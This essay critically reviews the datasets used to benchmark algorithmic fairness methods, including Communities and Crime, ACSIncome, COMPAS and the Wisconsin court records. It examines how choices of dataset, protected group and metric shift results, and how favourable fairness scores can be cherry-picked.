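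Town size causes a separate problem, even if everyone within a town is treated alike. In the next example, towns A and B are 60% Black and form the protected group, while C and D are 10% Black. All other residents are White.

| Town | Residents | Black residents | Predicted crimes per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 10,000 | 6,000 | 200 |
| C | 100,000 | 10,000 | 400 |
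| D | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The average prediction is 600 both for towns A and B and for towns C and D, so the model satisfies demographic parity between the two groups of towns. But most Black residents live in A and most White residents live in C. The average prediction for a resident's town is 857 among Black residents and 587 among White residents.

A researcher can correct for town size by weighting each community by its number of Black or White residents. This is easy with the version in original units, which gives populations and true percentages, but unreliable with the normalized file, which caps the populations of the largest cities. Weighting would also make the results depend heavily on a few big cities, and it cannot show differences among residents of the same town.

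Because the units are communities and the outcome is reported crime, Petrulionyte and colleagues rightly describe their experiment as a test of methods and make no claim about fairness to individuals.

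## How much results depend on the dataset and the protected attribute

The accuracy lost to a fairness intervention on ACSIncome varies by state, and papers using Communities and Crime differ on which towns form the protected group. Two studies led by Jan Simson measured how much such choices affect results on other datasets. One reviewed 142 publications, and the other tested seven fairness methods on 44 datasets.

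### Which datasets researchers use

The table compares four counts. Fabris and colleagues counted articles from 2014 to June 2021, two months before the release of folktables. Simson and colleagues counted only experiments from the same period that test classifiers on tabular data. They then added about 64 dataset uses in papers from two 2023 conferences. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) examined 95 software engineering papers and updated its search in September 2025.

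| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues, to 2021 | Simson and colleagues, to 2021 | Simson and colleagues, 2023 | Nepomuceno and Petrillo, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 | 84 | 13 | 48 |
| COMPAS | 81 | 69 | 8 | 30 |
| German Credit | 35 | 26 | 4 | 37 |
| Communities and Crime | 26 | 12 | 5 | Not in the top five |
| ACS data from folktables | – | – | 10 | Not in the top five |

The two counts of articles using Communities and Crime up to 2021 differ (26 and 12) largely because Simson and colleagues left out regression, the task in ten of the 26 articles. The dataset's share rose from 4.3% to 7.8% in their 2023 sample, but that sample covers every kind of task, and the 7.8% is only five papers, some of which may be about regression. Folktables became the second most used source within two years, though it had not replaced Adult.

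German Credit is the second most used dataset among the software engineering papers, although nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from it. Researchers sometimes choose datasets based on which columns are available. *FairRF* covers five datasets but studies combinations of protected attributes only on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, because those three provide two protected attributes each.

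### Attributes and people that experiments leave out

Simson and colleagues reviewed the articles in Fabris and colleagues' collection that test classifiers on tabular data. Simson and two research assistants spent months reading the papers, their appendices and any code they could find. For each of the 280 paper-dataset pairs, they recorded the version of the data, the features, the target and the protected attribute.

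None of the experiments up to 2021 covered religion or disability. Columns on socioeconomic status were available more often, but researchers seldom treated them as protected. In the 2023 papers, a few experiments covered property, disability or sexual orientation, and none covered religion. Privacy law partly explains the lack of data on religion and health, but not the neglect of property. Simson and colleagues suggest that people tend to see wealth and poverty as deserved, which discourages researchers from treating them as protected.

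ACSIncome omits the survey's answers on disability, so a researcher who wants to measure income predictions for disabled workers has to define a new task in folktables.

Researchers also leave out people whose group the data does record. The COMPAS file sorts defendants into six racial categories. Of the 69 papers that used it, 59 gave enough information to work out how they handled race. In 38 of the 59, the researchers deleted the smaller groups, in 20 they merged them, and in one they kept all six. Fifty-three papers ended up with exactly two groups. Only the paper that kept all six had separate groups for Asian and Native American defendants.

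The *FairlyUncertain* benchmark (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) compares one privileged class with one unprivileged class in each of its ten datasets, which include ACS data. The privileged class can be defined by a combination of attributes, such as race and sex in the case of white men.

### Small choices that reorder the models

Readers often cannot tell what a paper did with its data. Of the 262 experiments with a prediction task, 98 gave too little information to work out which features the model used, and another 34 left readers to guess. There was too little information about the target in 41 cases and about the protected attribute in 23. Matching code was available for only 108 of the 280 pairings.

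To find out whether this matters, Simson and colleagues looked at Bank Marketing, a dataset of phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell savings deposits. The target is whether the customer signed up. The original source offers four versions of the file, and nine papers in the review used two of them. The protected attribute was age, job or marital status, and researchers split age into two groups in three ways, such as comparing people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older. The nine papers used seven combinations of these choices, all under the same dataset name.

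Simson and colleagues trained 13 standard models on each of the seven versions and averaged the scores over ten random splits. They ranked the models by F1 score and by fairness. They call the fairness measure equalized odds, but their formula compares only true positive rates, so it is equal opportunity. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of versions, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

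The average correlation between versions was 0.747 for F1 and 0.04 for fairness. A researcher looking for the most accurate model would therefore make roughly the same choice on any of the seven versions, but one looking for the fairest model might not. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. The rankings were also unstable when the researchers repeated the test with methods designed for fairness.

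Some of this instability is expected. Several versions use different protected attributes, and a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single customers alike. The 13 models also differed by an average of 0.10 in fairness, compared with 0.20 in F1, so small changes could more easily reorder their fairness rankings. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable than those by equal opportunity. Simson and colleagues attribute this to sample size, because equal opportunity uses only part of the test set.

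### Seven methods on 44 datasets

The Bank Marketing test covers one dataset, while *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) uses FairGround, a corpus of 44 tabular datasets with a Python package that downloads and prepares them. Each version of a dataset is a separate entry, and the 44 entries come from about 22 sources. ACSIncome appears twice, once with 1,664,500 rows and once with 245,673, and the other four folktables tasks also appear twice. Communities and Crime appears in normalized and in original units, and COMPAS appears in three versions.

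The researchers paired each dataset with its protected attributes. If a dataset had fewer than four, they also tested the attributes in pairs, such as race combined with sex. This gave 136 combinations. On each, they ran an ordinary logistic regression as a baseline and seven fairness methods:

| Method | Stage | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Fair Representations | Before training | Replaces each record with a description that conceals the group |
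| Disparate Impact Remover | Before training | Adjusts each feature until its distribution is similar in both groups |
| Adversarial Debiasing | During training | Trains a second model to guess the group, and penalizes the first when the guess succeeds |
| Meta-Algorithm | During training | Solves one general problem that covers many fairness criteria |
| GerryFair | During training | Limits unfairness in many overlapping subgroups |
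| Grid Search Reduction | During training | Tries a fixed set of penalties in the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues |
| Group-specific thresholds | After training | Sets a separate cutoff for each group |

With five random splits, this made 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models. Raw scores are hard to compare across datasets, because a gap of 0.10 may be small on one and large on another. The researchers therefore subtracted the baseline's score on the same data and split:

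$$\Delta = \text{score}_{\text{method}} - \text{score}_{\text{baseline}}$$

If logistic regression has a demographic parity gap of 0.20 and a fairness method reduces it to 0.12, the method's delta is −0.08. For accuracy measures, a negative delta means the method did worse.

Many deltas were 0.01 or less in either direction, so the intervention changed almost nothing in those cases. Where changes were larger, fairer predictions often came with lower accuracy. Learning Fair Representations, Grid Search Reduction and Adversarial Debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied a lot and none ranked first throughout. Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and Adversarial Debiasing often improved fairness with a large loss of accuracy.

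Cruz and Hardt, by contrast, found that thresholds matched or beat every other method in all 11 of their settings. The two results are compatible because Cruz and Hardt compared accuracy at equal levels of fairness, while FairGround scores accuracy and fairness separately. With separate scores, even a constant model would get perfect fairness. It is also unclear which post-processing method FairGround tested. Its text describes the thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, but an appendix table lists "CalibratedEqOdds", the name of a different method in the AI Fairness 360 toolkit. FairGround is therefore weak evidence against the conjecture about thresholds.

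The choice of datasets can determine which methods look good. In a comparison of seven methods on 44 datasets, each method had the best score for true positive rates on at least one dataset. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the three datasets researchers use most, only four of the methods came first. A researcher who tested only on these datasets might conclude that the other three methods are never worth using.

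### When other features reveal the group

Simson and colleagues also looked for dataset properties that predict how well a method will do. For each method, they trained a random forest to predict the delta from properties such as the number of rows, the share of missing values and the difference in base rates. One property, how well the other features predict the protected attribute, was important for every method.

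One way to measure how much a dataset's features reveal about the protected attribute is to train a model to predict the group and calculate its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one group than to a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the features reveal the group completely.

Results are likely to depend on how much the features reveal about the protected attribute. If the features contained no information about the group, a model using only those features would give positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, so demographic parity would hold without any intervention. If the features reveal the group almost completely, nearly everything useful for prediction may also carry information about the group, and removing that information can greatly reduce accuracy. Adult's relationship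 column and the family columns in Communities and Crime are examples of features that reveal the group.

Differences in base rates mattered greatly for some methods and very little for others. Adversarial Debiasing depended more on the types of columns in the data, such as the share of yes-or-no features, than on how predictable the group was. These results show which properties go with success or failure, but don't explain why. Many of the 136 combinations share source data, so they are not independent tests.

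### How to pick a favorable result

A researcher who can choose among datasets, groups and metrics can make a useless method look good. In the invented example below, a new method has no effect on average. The numbers are percentage-point changes in the gap between groups, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Dataset | Protected group | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
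| ACSIncome | Women | −3 | +2 |
| ACSIncome | Non-White workers | +1 | −4 |
| Communities and Crime | Top quarter by share Black | +4 | −1 |
| Communities and Crime | Majority non-White | −2 | +3 |
| Adult | Women | +3 | −3 |
| Adult | Non-White people | −4 | +4 |

The 12 numbers add up to zero, but the researcher could report only demographic parity, and only for women on ACSIncome, majority non-White towns in Communities and Crime, and non-White people on Adult. In those results, the method reduces the gap on all three datasets, by 3 points on average. A critic could use the same metric with the other three groups and report that the gap grows by 2.7 points on average. Neither paper would look suspicious, because other researchers have used each of these groups.

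Suppose each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. A researcher who fixes one group and one metric for each dataset in advance has a 12.5% chance of an improvement on all three datasets, while one who picks the best of four numbers for each dataset has an 82% chance.

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) named this practice after p-hacking, in which scientists search through analyses until one is statistically significant. The paper simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a model that was equally accurate for everyone. By chance, some attributes still showed large gaps between groups. Two imaginary loan applicants could therefore each find a group for which the model seemed unfair, while the lender could point to other attributes with no gap.

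Another test used real data from a US medical survey and a model that predicts how much patients use health services. Eight of 12 fairness metrics indicated bias against Black patients and four indicated bias against white patients, so someone could support either conclusion by choosing a suitable metric.

Researchers can choose a favorable result while keeping the metric fixed. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) used ACSPublicCoverage, the folktables task on public health insurance, with race as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the only metric. They trained models with 61,440 combinations of design choices and evaluated each model in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared White people with everyone else or all racial groups with one another, whether they excluded small groups, and whom they tested, such as everyone, only US citizens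 or only residents of Los Angeles.

For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model, chosen because its variation was typical, had a violation of 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under the most favorable one.

Very small groups probably cause much of this variation. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If a test set has only two members of that group with public coverage, the group's true positive rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the largest gap between any two groups will often be close to 1. Comparing White people with everyone else avoids this noise. The 0.9 spread is therefore partly due to chance, but a developer who wants a low score can exploit chance as easily as a real difference.

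### Proposed remedies and their limits

Simson and colleagues ask researchers to report the data version, features, target and protected attribute they use, and to publish the code that prepares the data. This lets readers see the choices, which can still be wrong. For example, of the 22 papers in their review that used German Credit, ten reported taking sex or gender from a column that does not contain it.

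FairGround provides shared defaults, which make results from different papers easier to compare. Its package documents how it handles missing values, categories and protected groups, and users can change each setting. But some defaults repeat practices that cause problems elsewhere. The experiments used a setting that reduces every protected attribute to a majority group and a minority group, so ACSIncome's nine racial categories become White and everyone else. The package also fills missing numbers with the column's median, so if a researcher keeps the police columns in Communities and Crime, 84% of the communities get the same values in them.

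Shared software can also spread mistakes. FairGround's two copies of Communities and Crime have 1,993 and 2,214 rows, each one fewer than the original, perhaps because the software reads the first row as column names. Losing one town hardly matters, but a more serious error would affect every paper that used the package.

Another remedy is to test on more varied data. Simson and colleagues wrote an algorithm that selects collections from FairGround's 136 combinations, aiming to make fairness methods behave as differently as possible within each collection. It starts with the combination whose deltas correlate least with those of the others, then repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. The small collection has five combinations and the larger one has 22.

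The larger collection includes ACSIncome with race as the protected attribute and both versions of Communities and Crime, one with the share of Asian residents as the protected attribute and the other with the share of residents aged 12 to 21. The algorithm selects combinations only by how methods behave on them, so it can select an attribute that nobody has shown to need protection. Selecting for varied behavior also doesn't guarantee varied sources, since six of the 22 combinations come from the ACS and three from COMPAS.

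The corpus is also mostly American. Simson and colleagues report that nearly 60% of its datasets are from the United States. Their list includes 25 American datasets out of 44 (57%), and ten of the 25 are ACS tables. In the larger varied collection, 15 of 22 datasets (68%) are American. They built another collection with at most one dataset per country, but it has only ten datasets, one of them synthetic. No African or South American country has a dataset of its own in the corpus. A method could do well on every dataset and still be untested on groups that matter elsewhere, such as castes in India.

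Researchers can also report many specifications instead of one, which psychologists call multiverse analysis. Simson and colleagues recommend it for fairness, and recommend publishing the full distribution of scores alongside the final model. Evaluating one model in 28 ways takes little compute because it requires no retraining. Training every combination of design choices takes a lot, but a random 1% sample of the combinations identified the most influential choices almost as well as the full set did. The sample was much less reliable for ranking the minor choices.

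Someone still has to decide which specifications to include, and a wide range of scores does not show which specification fits a particular use. A developer could also run the whole analysis privately and publish only the best score, a misuse that Simson and colleagues warn against.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the protected attributes and justifying the metric before looking at the results. Researchers who test many attributes should also widen their confidence intervals to allow for chance findings. In the medical survey, the true positive rates of Black and white patients differed by 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for all 134 attributes tested, the interval included zero. But a company that wants to appear fair could abuse this correction by testing race along with 133 irrelevant attributes, so that the racial gap is no longer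 statistically significant.

Meding and Hagendorff also propose preregistration, in which researchers submit their plan to a journal before they run the study. This works best when nobody has seen the data, but Adult has been public since 1996 and Communities and Crime since 2009, so researchers may already know which choices favor their method. It would be safer if someone other than the method's inventors chose the datasets, groups and metrics. Fixed collections such as FairGround's come close to that if researchers report results on the whole collection.

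## What these benchmarks can say about real decisions

A method can do well on every benchmark dataset and still have unknown effects at a bank or a police department. Fairness metrics compare predictions, and a prediction affects people only when someone acts on it. Judging the effect requires knowing who decides, what happens to people who get a positive prediction, and whether that helps or harms them. Nobody can know this for ACSIncome or Communities and Crime, because neither dataset comes from a decision.

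### Predictions without a decision

No bank or agency grants or refuses anything because a model predicts that someone earns more than $50,000. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* suggests that income predictions from UCI Adult could help with lending or hiring, but neither use is convincing. A lender can ask for proof of income and mainly wants to know whether the applicant will repay, which the survey does not cover. An employer sets the salary, so income is a result of the hiring decision.

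Whom an error hurts also depends on the decision. In the 2018 data, the boosted tree model in *Retiring Adult* correctly identified a larger share of White high earners than of Black high earners. If a credit card company raised the limits of predicted high earners, Black high earners would miss out more often. If a city instead gave cheaper bus fares to everyone the model did not label a high earner, the same errors would give Black high earners discounts they don't qualify for. The people harmed would then be low earners mislabeled as high earners, and equal opportunity does not measure errors on low earners.

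For Communities and Crime, *A Convex Framework* imagines police departments assigning units by predicted crime, though Redmond and Baveja collected the data to match similar departments. Even if a state did act on the predictions, the harm would depend on what it did:

| What a "high-crime" prediction brings | Town wrongly labeled high-crime | Town wrongly labeled low-crime |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols that stop and search residents | Residents face needless stops | Residents may get too little protection |
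| Money for violence prevention | The town gets money it does not need | The town goes without help |

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* measures false positive rates on the Communities and Crime data, which suits decisions about where to send patrols. For decisions about where to spend prevention money, the false negative rate would matter more.

Other papers settle the question by how they code the outcome, often without discussing it. Le Quy and colleagues make high crime the positive class. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), a welfare analysis of automated decisions, reverses the crime rate so that higher values mean a more desirable outcome. That coding is reasonable if predictions affect house prices, but wrong if they determine who gets help.

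### Do the targets measure what they name?

Fabris and colleagues distinguish what researchers want to measure from what they observe. A difference between the two is especially harmful when it varies between groups, because a model can then be fair on the recorded data but unfair in reality.

The income in ACSIncome is what respondents reported. Errors matter most near the $50,000 threshold, a round number that people may give as an approximation. Someone who earns $51,000 and reports $50,000 gets a negative label. Suppose groups a and b each include 40 high earners, eight of whom earn just over the threshold. Everyone in group a gives an exact figure, while the eight in group b round down to $50,000. The data then show 40 high earners in group a and 32 in group b. A model that predicts these labels perfectly satisfies equal opportunity on the data, but it finds only 32 of the 40 real high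 earners in group b, or 80%.

Most people know roughly what they earn, and rounding habits may well be similar across groups in the real survey, so the target is a fairly good record of income. It becomes a poor target only when a researcher uses it to measure something else, such as creditworthiness or ability.

The crime target has larger problems, but bias in whom officers arrest does not enter it directly. Communities and Crime uses the FBI's Uniform Crime Reports, a program that collects offense figures from police agencies, as PolicyMap explains in *Don't Do the Crime If You Can't Spend Some Time*. A robbery counts whether or not the police arrest anyone. Arrest bias is a more direct problem in COMPAS, the file of Florida defendants, where the target is whether the police booked a person again. Someone who reoffends without being caught is recorded as not reoffending, and someone in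 a heavily patrolled neighborhood is more likely to be caught.

The recorded crime rate depends on whether victims go to the police, whether officers write the offense down, and how each state counts it, as the dispute over rape figures showed. These errors can run in the opposite direction from those in arrest data. Suppose two towns both have 1,000 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, but the police record 60% of them in one town and 40% in the other, where residents trust the police less. The recorded rates are 600 and 400, so the town with less trust looks safer. A model that predicted recorded rates perfectly would reproduce the difference, and an agency using it to protect residents would send that town too few officers. Heavy patrolling can instead raise the recorded rate, because officers who are present see more fights and record more assaults.

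Nobody can tell from the file which effect is larger. This weakens any method that assumes the direction of the bias, such as one that assumes recorded figures exaggerate crime in places with more Black residents. The version in original units offers a partial check because its 18 possible targets, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, include murder, which the police seldom miss. But at the 1995 national rate of about eight per 100,000, a town of median size would have had about two murders that year, too few for a reliable rate.

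### Criticism of risk-assessment data as a benchmark

The most detailed case against using such data as a benchmark concerns COMPAS and similar files. In *It's COMPASlicated*, which they first posted in June 2021, Bao, Zhou and colleagues examine datasets from risk assessment instruments, the tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The group includes computer scientists and people who work on criminal justice. They find bias in every part of a row:

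- **The target.** Re-arrest stands in for reoffending. Missing a court date stands in for fleeing, though many people miss court because of work, transport or scheduling.
- **The protected attribute.** Officers often assign race, and one study found their entries inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as Black.
- **The features.** Criminal history reflects local policing. A former public defender in New Orleans recalled that three past arrests meant little for a Black man, because the police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things.
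- **The sample.** Researchers can observe whether someone is arrested again only if a judge released that person.

Processing mistakes add to these problems. ProPublica, the news organization that compiled the COMPAS file, required two years of follow-up for people who did not reoffend but not for those who did. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that this left too many reoffenders in the file and made its two-year recidivism rates too high.

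Bao and colleagues' other main argument is that a fair score does not guarantee a fair outcome, even with perfect data, because people decide how to use it. Kentucky released some low-risk defendants automatically, while judges elsewhere could ignore the score, and many did. Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest scores, although the instrument's guidelines rule out that use. Across instruments, the predicted chance of re-arrest for a "high-risk" person ranged from 10% to 42%.

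The table shows which of these criticisms apply to the two datasets here.

| Criticism of risk-assessment data | ACSIncome | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests stand in for offenses | Does not apply | Does not apply, but the police still do the recording |
| Officials assign race | Does not apply: households report it | Does not apply: the shares come from the census |
| Features reflect biased policing | Does not apply | Mostly does not apply, since researchers usually drop the police columns |
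| Earlier decisions hide outcomes | Does not apply, though the filter removes people without work | Does not apply, though missing rape counts remove some places |
| A decision-maker comes between score and outcome | Applies: nobody has said who that would be | Applies, for the same reason |
| Researchers mistake the "positive" label for a good outcome | Depends on the imagined use | Applies |
| Readers may take results as findings about criminal justice | Little risk | Applies |

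The objections about use carry over, but most of the objections to data quality do not. Confusion over labels is a real problem. One of Bao's co-authors had reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the preferred outcome for a defendant, only because it was labeled positive in the dataset.

The argument about publishing habits also applies here. Reviewers sometimes ask for another experiment during a rebuttal period of less than a week, which encourages researchers to use any free dataset with records of people and a demographic column. Leaving out a familiar dataset can get a paper rejected. Bao and colleagues advise against using criminal justice data as a generic example and recommend well-designed simulations instead.

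Researchers have followed this advice unevenly. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but keeps COMPAS for a technical comparison with an earlier method tested on it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still uses COMPAS as its real-world case. The unfairness that researchers measure on COMPAS may also be partly an artifact. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models had very different error rates for each group, but that the gap in false positive rates was only 1.8 to 3 percentage points when many models were combined.

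### The case for benchmarks that only compare methods

Ding and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism and cite Bao and colleagues in support. They note that social scientists use census data to study inequality in income, housing and education, and say that *Retiring Adult* does not contribute to that work. They offer the ACS tasks for comparing methods, studying how fairness criteria relate to one another, and testing whether a method still works in a new place. In their datasheet, they add that nobody should base substantive investigations of inequality purely on these datasets.

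Benchmarks can support the kind of claim that Cruz and Hardt make, that thresholds beat other methods at a given level of fairness. The claim is about algorithms, so testing it is useful even if nobody needs an income prediction. If a method designed to achieve parity fails to do so on clean survey data, there is little reason to trust it on messier records. Success is much weaker evidence, because method rankings change with the dataset and the protected group.

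The researchers sometimes go beyond the limits they set for themselves. They present the larger gap in true positive rates in 2018 than in 1994 as evidence that disparities persist despite social progress, and name persistent social inequality as a fundamental reason. The 1994 and 2018 files differ too much to support that claim about American society. The researchers also suggest that answers about transfer between places would matter for policy on risk-assessment tools, which is plausible but needs evidence from such tools.

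Fabris and colleagues are more skeptical. They advise readers to distrust sweeping real-world claims from experiments on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They grant these datasets one basic merit: the data come from human processes, include protected attributes and have different base rates across groups. Using them at least shows that a researcher did not invent data to suit the algorithm. They don't mention ACSIncome or Communities and Crime in this warning, but their reasoning applies to both.

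The same survey describes Adult's task as contrived and those of COMPAS and German Credit as realistic, yet the realistic datasets have worse data. This is partly because a real decision prevents some outcomes from being observed. German Credit includes only people who received loans from the bank, so nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The Census Bureau can record everyone's income because no such decision determines whose income is observed. Datasets closer to real decisions will therefore usually be harder to interpret.

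### Predicting crime in Bristol

Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, tested fairness methods on public records from Bristol City Council in England. The records cover the city's 34 wards, the areas that elect councillors. Each of the 2,481 rows describes one type of crime in one ward in one year from 2016 to 2022. The features cover jobs, school absence, free school meals, youth offenders, and the ward's racial and religious make-up. The target is the number of crimes per 1,000 residents.

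They trained several standard models in two ways, on data from 2016 to 2021 with 2022 as the test year, and on a random 80% of the rows. They dropped linear regression, and the other models accounted for about 90% of the variation in crime rates. That figure probably overstates how well the models predict, because some types of crime are always far more common than others, and a random split puts the same ward in both the training and the test data.

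To measure fairness, the researchers split wards into high and low groups by each racial or religious group's share of residents, using the midpoint between the lowest and highest values. They then compared the model's average error in the two groups. Errors were generally larger in wards with more minority residents, and the gap was widest when wards were split by their share of Chinese residents. The researchers also tried four interventions. Oversampling repeats rows from the smaller group, MixUp creates artificial rows by blending real ones, perturbation adds random noise to repeated rows, and reweighting gives the smaller group more influence in training.

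The table shows some of the results for the Chinese share. Each figure is the difference in average error between wards with high and low shares, in crimes per 1,000 residents.

| Model and test data | No intervention | Oversampling | MixUp | Perturbation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 2022 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.3 | 20.3 |
| Neural network, 2022 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 24.4 | 14.6 |
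| Neural network, random rows | 13.5 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| Boosted trees, random rows | 19.0 | 13.8 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

Bo and colleagues called an intervention effective if it cut the gap by more than 25%. Across four racial or religious shares, four models, two splits and four interventions, only nine of 128 tests met this threshold. Three were among the 64 tests on 2022 data and six among the 64 on random rows. Some interventions made the gap much wider.

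The researchers attribute the failures to the data. More than half of the features shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. The government changed the rules for free school meals in 2018, and the Covid lockdowns cut crime. The racial and religious shares come from the 2021 census, so they are out of date for other years. Other columns also carry information about race and religion, so gaps remained after the researchers deleted the race and religion columns.

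These explanations are only partly convincing. Changes over time cannot be the main cause, because 58 of the 64 tests on random rows also failed. Deleting the columns also had a less uniform effect than the paper suggests. For the neural network on random rows, the gap for the Chinese share stayed at about 13.5, but the gap for the White share fell from 2.5 to 0.6. Deletion was effective for five of the 12 shares by the paper's 25% rule.

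The way the groups were defined may explain more. Most wards are less than 1% Chinese, while Central is 7.6% Chinese, so the cutoff is at least 3.8%. The "high" group must be very small, and may be Central alone. If Central is the city's shopping and nightlife district, as its name suggests, visitors raise its crime rate per resident, and errors are usually large where the rate is high. The biggest gap in the study may therefore have little to do with Central's Chinese residents. Repeating a few rows from one unusual ward also gives a model no new information.

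Unlike the reductions method, none of the four interventions directly limits the difference in errors between groups. The study is therefore good evidence that simple rebalancing often fails on small, uneven local data, but weak evidence that no algorithm could do better. It also describes a gap for wards with many African and Muslim residents as unfairness to African people, although each row of its data represents a place rather than a person.

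The experiment is closer to a real use than Communities and Crime because the data are recent, local and of a kind that councils publish. It also covers religion, which the experiments that Simson and colleagues reviewed left out. But it still involves no real decision. Bo and colleagues chose models like those in police tools such as Durham's HART, which uses a random forest, but did not study any system in use. They present the results from one city as an early warning.

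### Sentencing in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin court records do contain decisions. In *WCLD*, Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) used about 2.5 million of the state's criminal records to build a dataset of 1,476,967 cases from 2000 to 2018. The target is whether the defendant committed another crime within two years of the judgment. In *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, an earlier paper on the same data, Li, Goel and Ash (2022) assume that a judge would see the prediction when choosing a sentence. Under that assumption, the judge makes the decision and a false positive clearly harms the defendant.

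The dataset is large enough to study groups too small to analyze in the COMPAS sample, which has only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. The table gives results for an XGBoost model that did not use race.

| Group | Cases | New crime within two years, if known | Outcome missing | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 964,922 | 40.3% | 6.7% | 21.6% | 51.1% |
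| Black | 333,036 | 46.4% | 12.9% | 24.5% | 47.9% |
| Hispanic | 101,607 | 38.8% | 6.5% | 20.2% | 56.7% |
| Native American | 63,862 | 56.5% | 6.9% | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| Asian | 13,540 | 37.8% | 7.7% | 22.0% | 49.4% |

The Wisconsin model is 65.9% accurate, compared with about 58% for predicting no new crime every time. Its false positive rate is highest for Native Americans, whom COMPAS studies generally leave out. With logistic regression, the false positive rates for Black and White defendants were 16.7% and 14.8% in Wisconsin, a much smaller gap than the 35% and 17% that an earlier study reported for COMPAS. A researcher who knew only the Florida COMPAS data would expect a larger gap between Black and White defendants in Wisconsin and could miss the high rate for Native Americans.

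Other findings also do not hold across datasets. Ash and colleagues report that adding facts about a defendant's neighborhood made the Wisconsin models fairer, whereas earlier research on COMPAS found the reverse. They also trained models on successive two-year periods and tested each on later cases. The gap in false positive rates fell from 8 percentage points for the earliest models to under 2 for the latest. On ACSIncome, by contrast, the parity gap hardly changed between 2014 and 2018, though that is a much shorter period.

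The decision that makes this dataset realistic also damages its target. A person in prison has little chance to commit a new crime outside, so the researchers treat the outcome as missing when a sentence is longer than 180 days. This affects Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. The missing cases could change the comparison considerably. If none of the Black defendants with missing outcomes would have committed a new crime, the rate for all Black defendants would be

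$$0.464 \times (1 - 0.129) \approx 40\%$$

and if all of them would have, it would be about 53%. The same calculation for White defendants gives 38% and 44%. The true difference between the groups could therefore lie anywhere from about 4 points in one direction to 16 in the other, compared with the 6 points in the data. The extremes are unlikely, but no algorithm can recover the missing outcomes from the file alone.

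Most of Bao and colleagues' objections to COMPAS also apply here. The agency that filed the case generally supplied the defendant's race, which the court system describes as subjective, and about 5% of defendants appear as White in some cases and as another race in others. The target excludes crimes in other states and crimes that never led to a conviction. For violent crime, the researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, sort about 45,000 charge descriptions into violent and nonviolent. They had no correct labels to check its answers against, and it sometimes classified the same description differently when asked again.

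Ash and colleagues restrict the data to academic research and warn against reading its statistics as the truth about any group. But unlike ACSIncome and Communities and Crime, the dataset includes a code for the judge in each case. Because judges differ in severity, researchers can compare similar defendants who came before strict and lenient judges, and use the lenient judges' cases to estimate some of the outcomes that can't be observed because of the strict judges' sentences.
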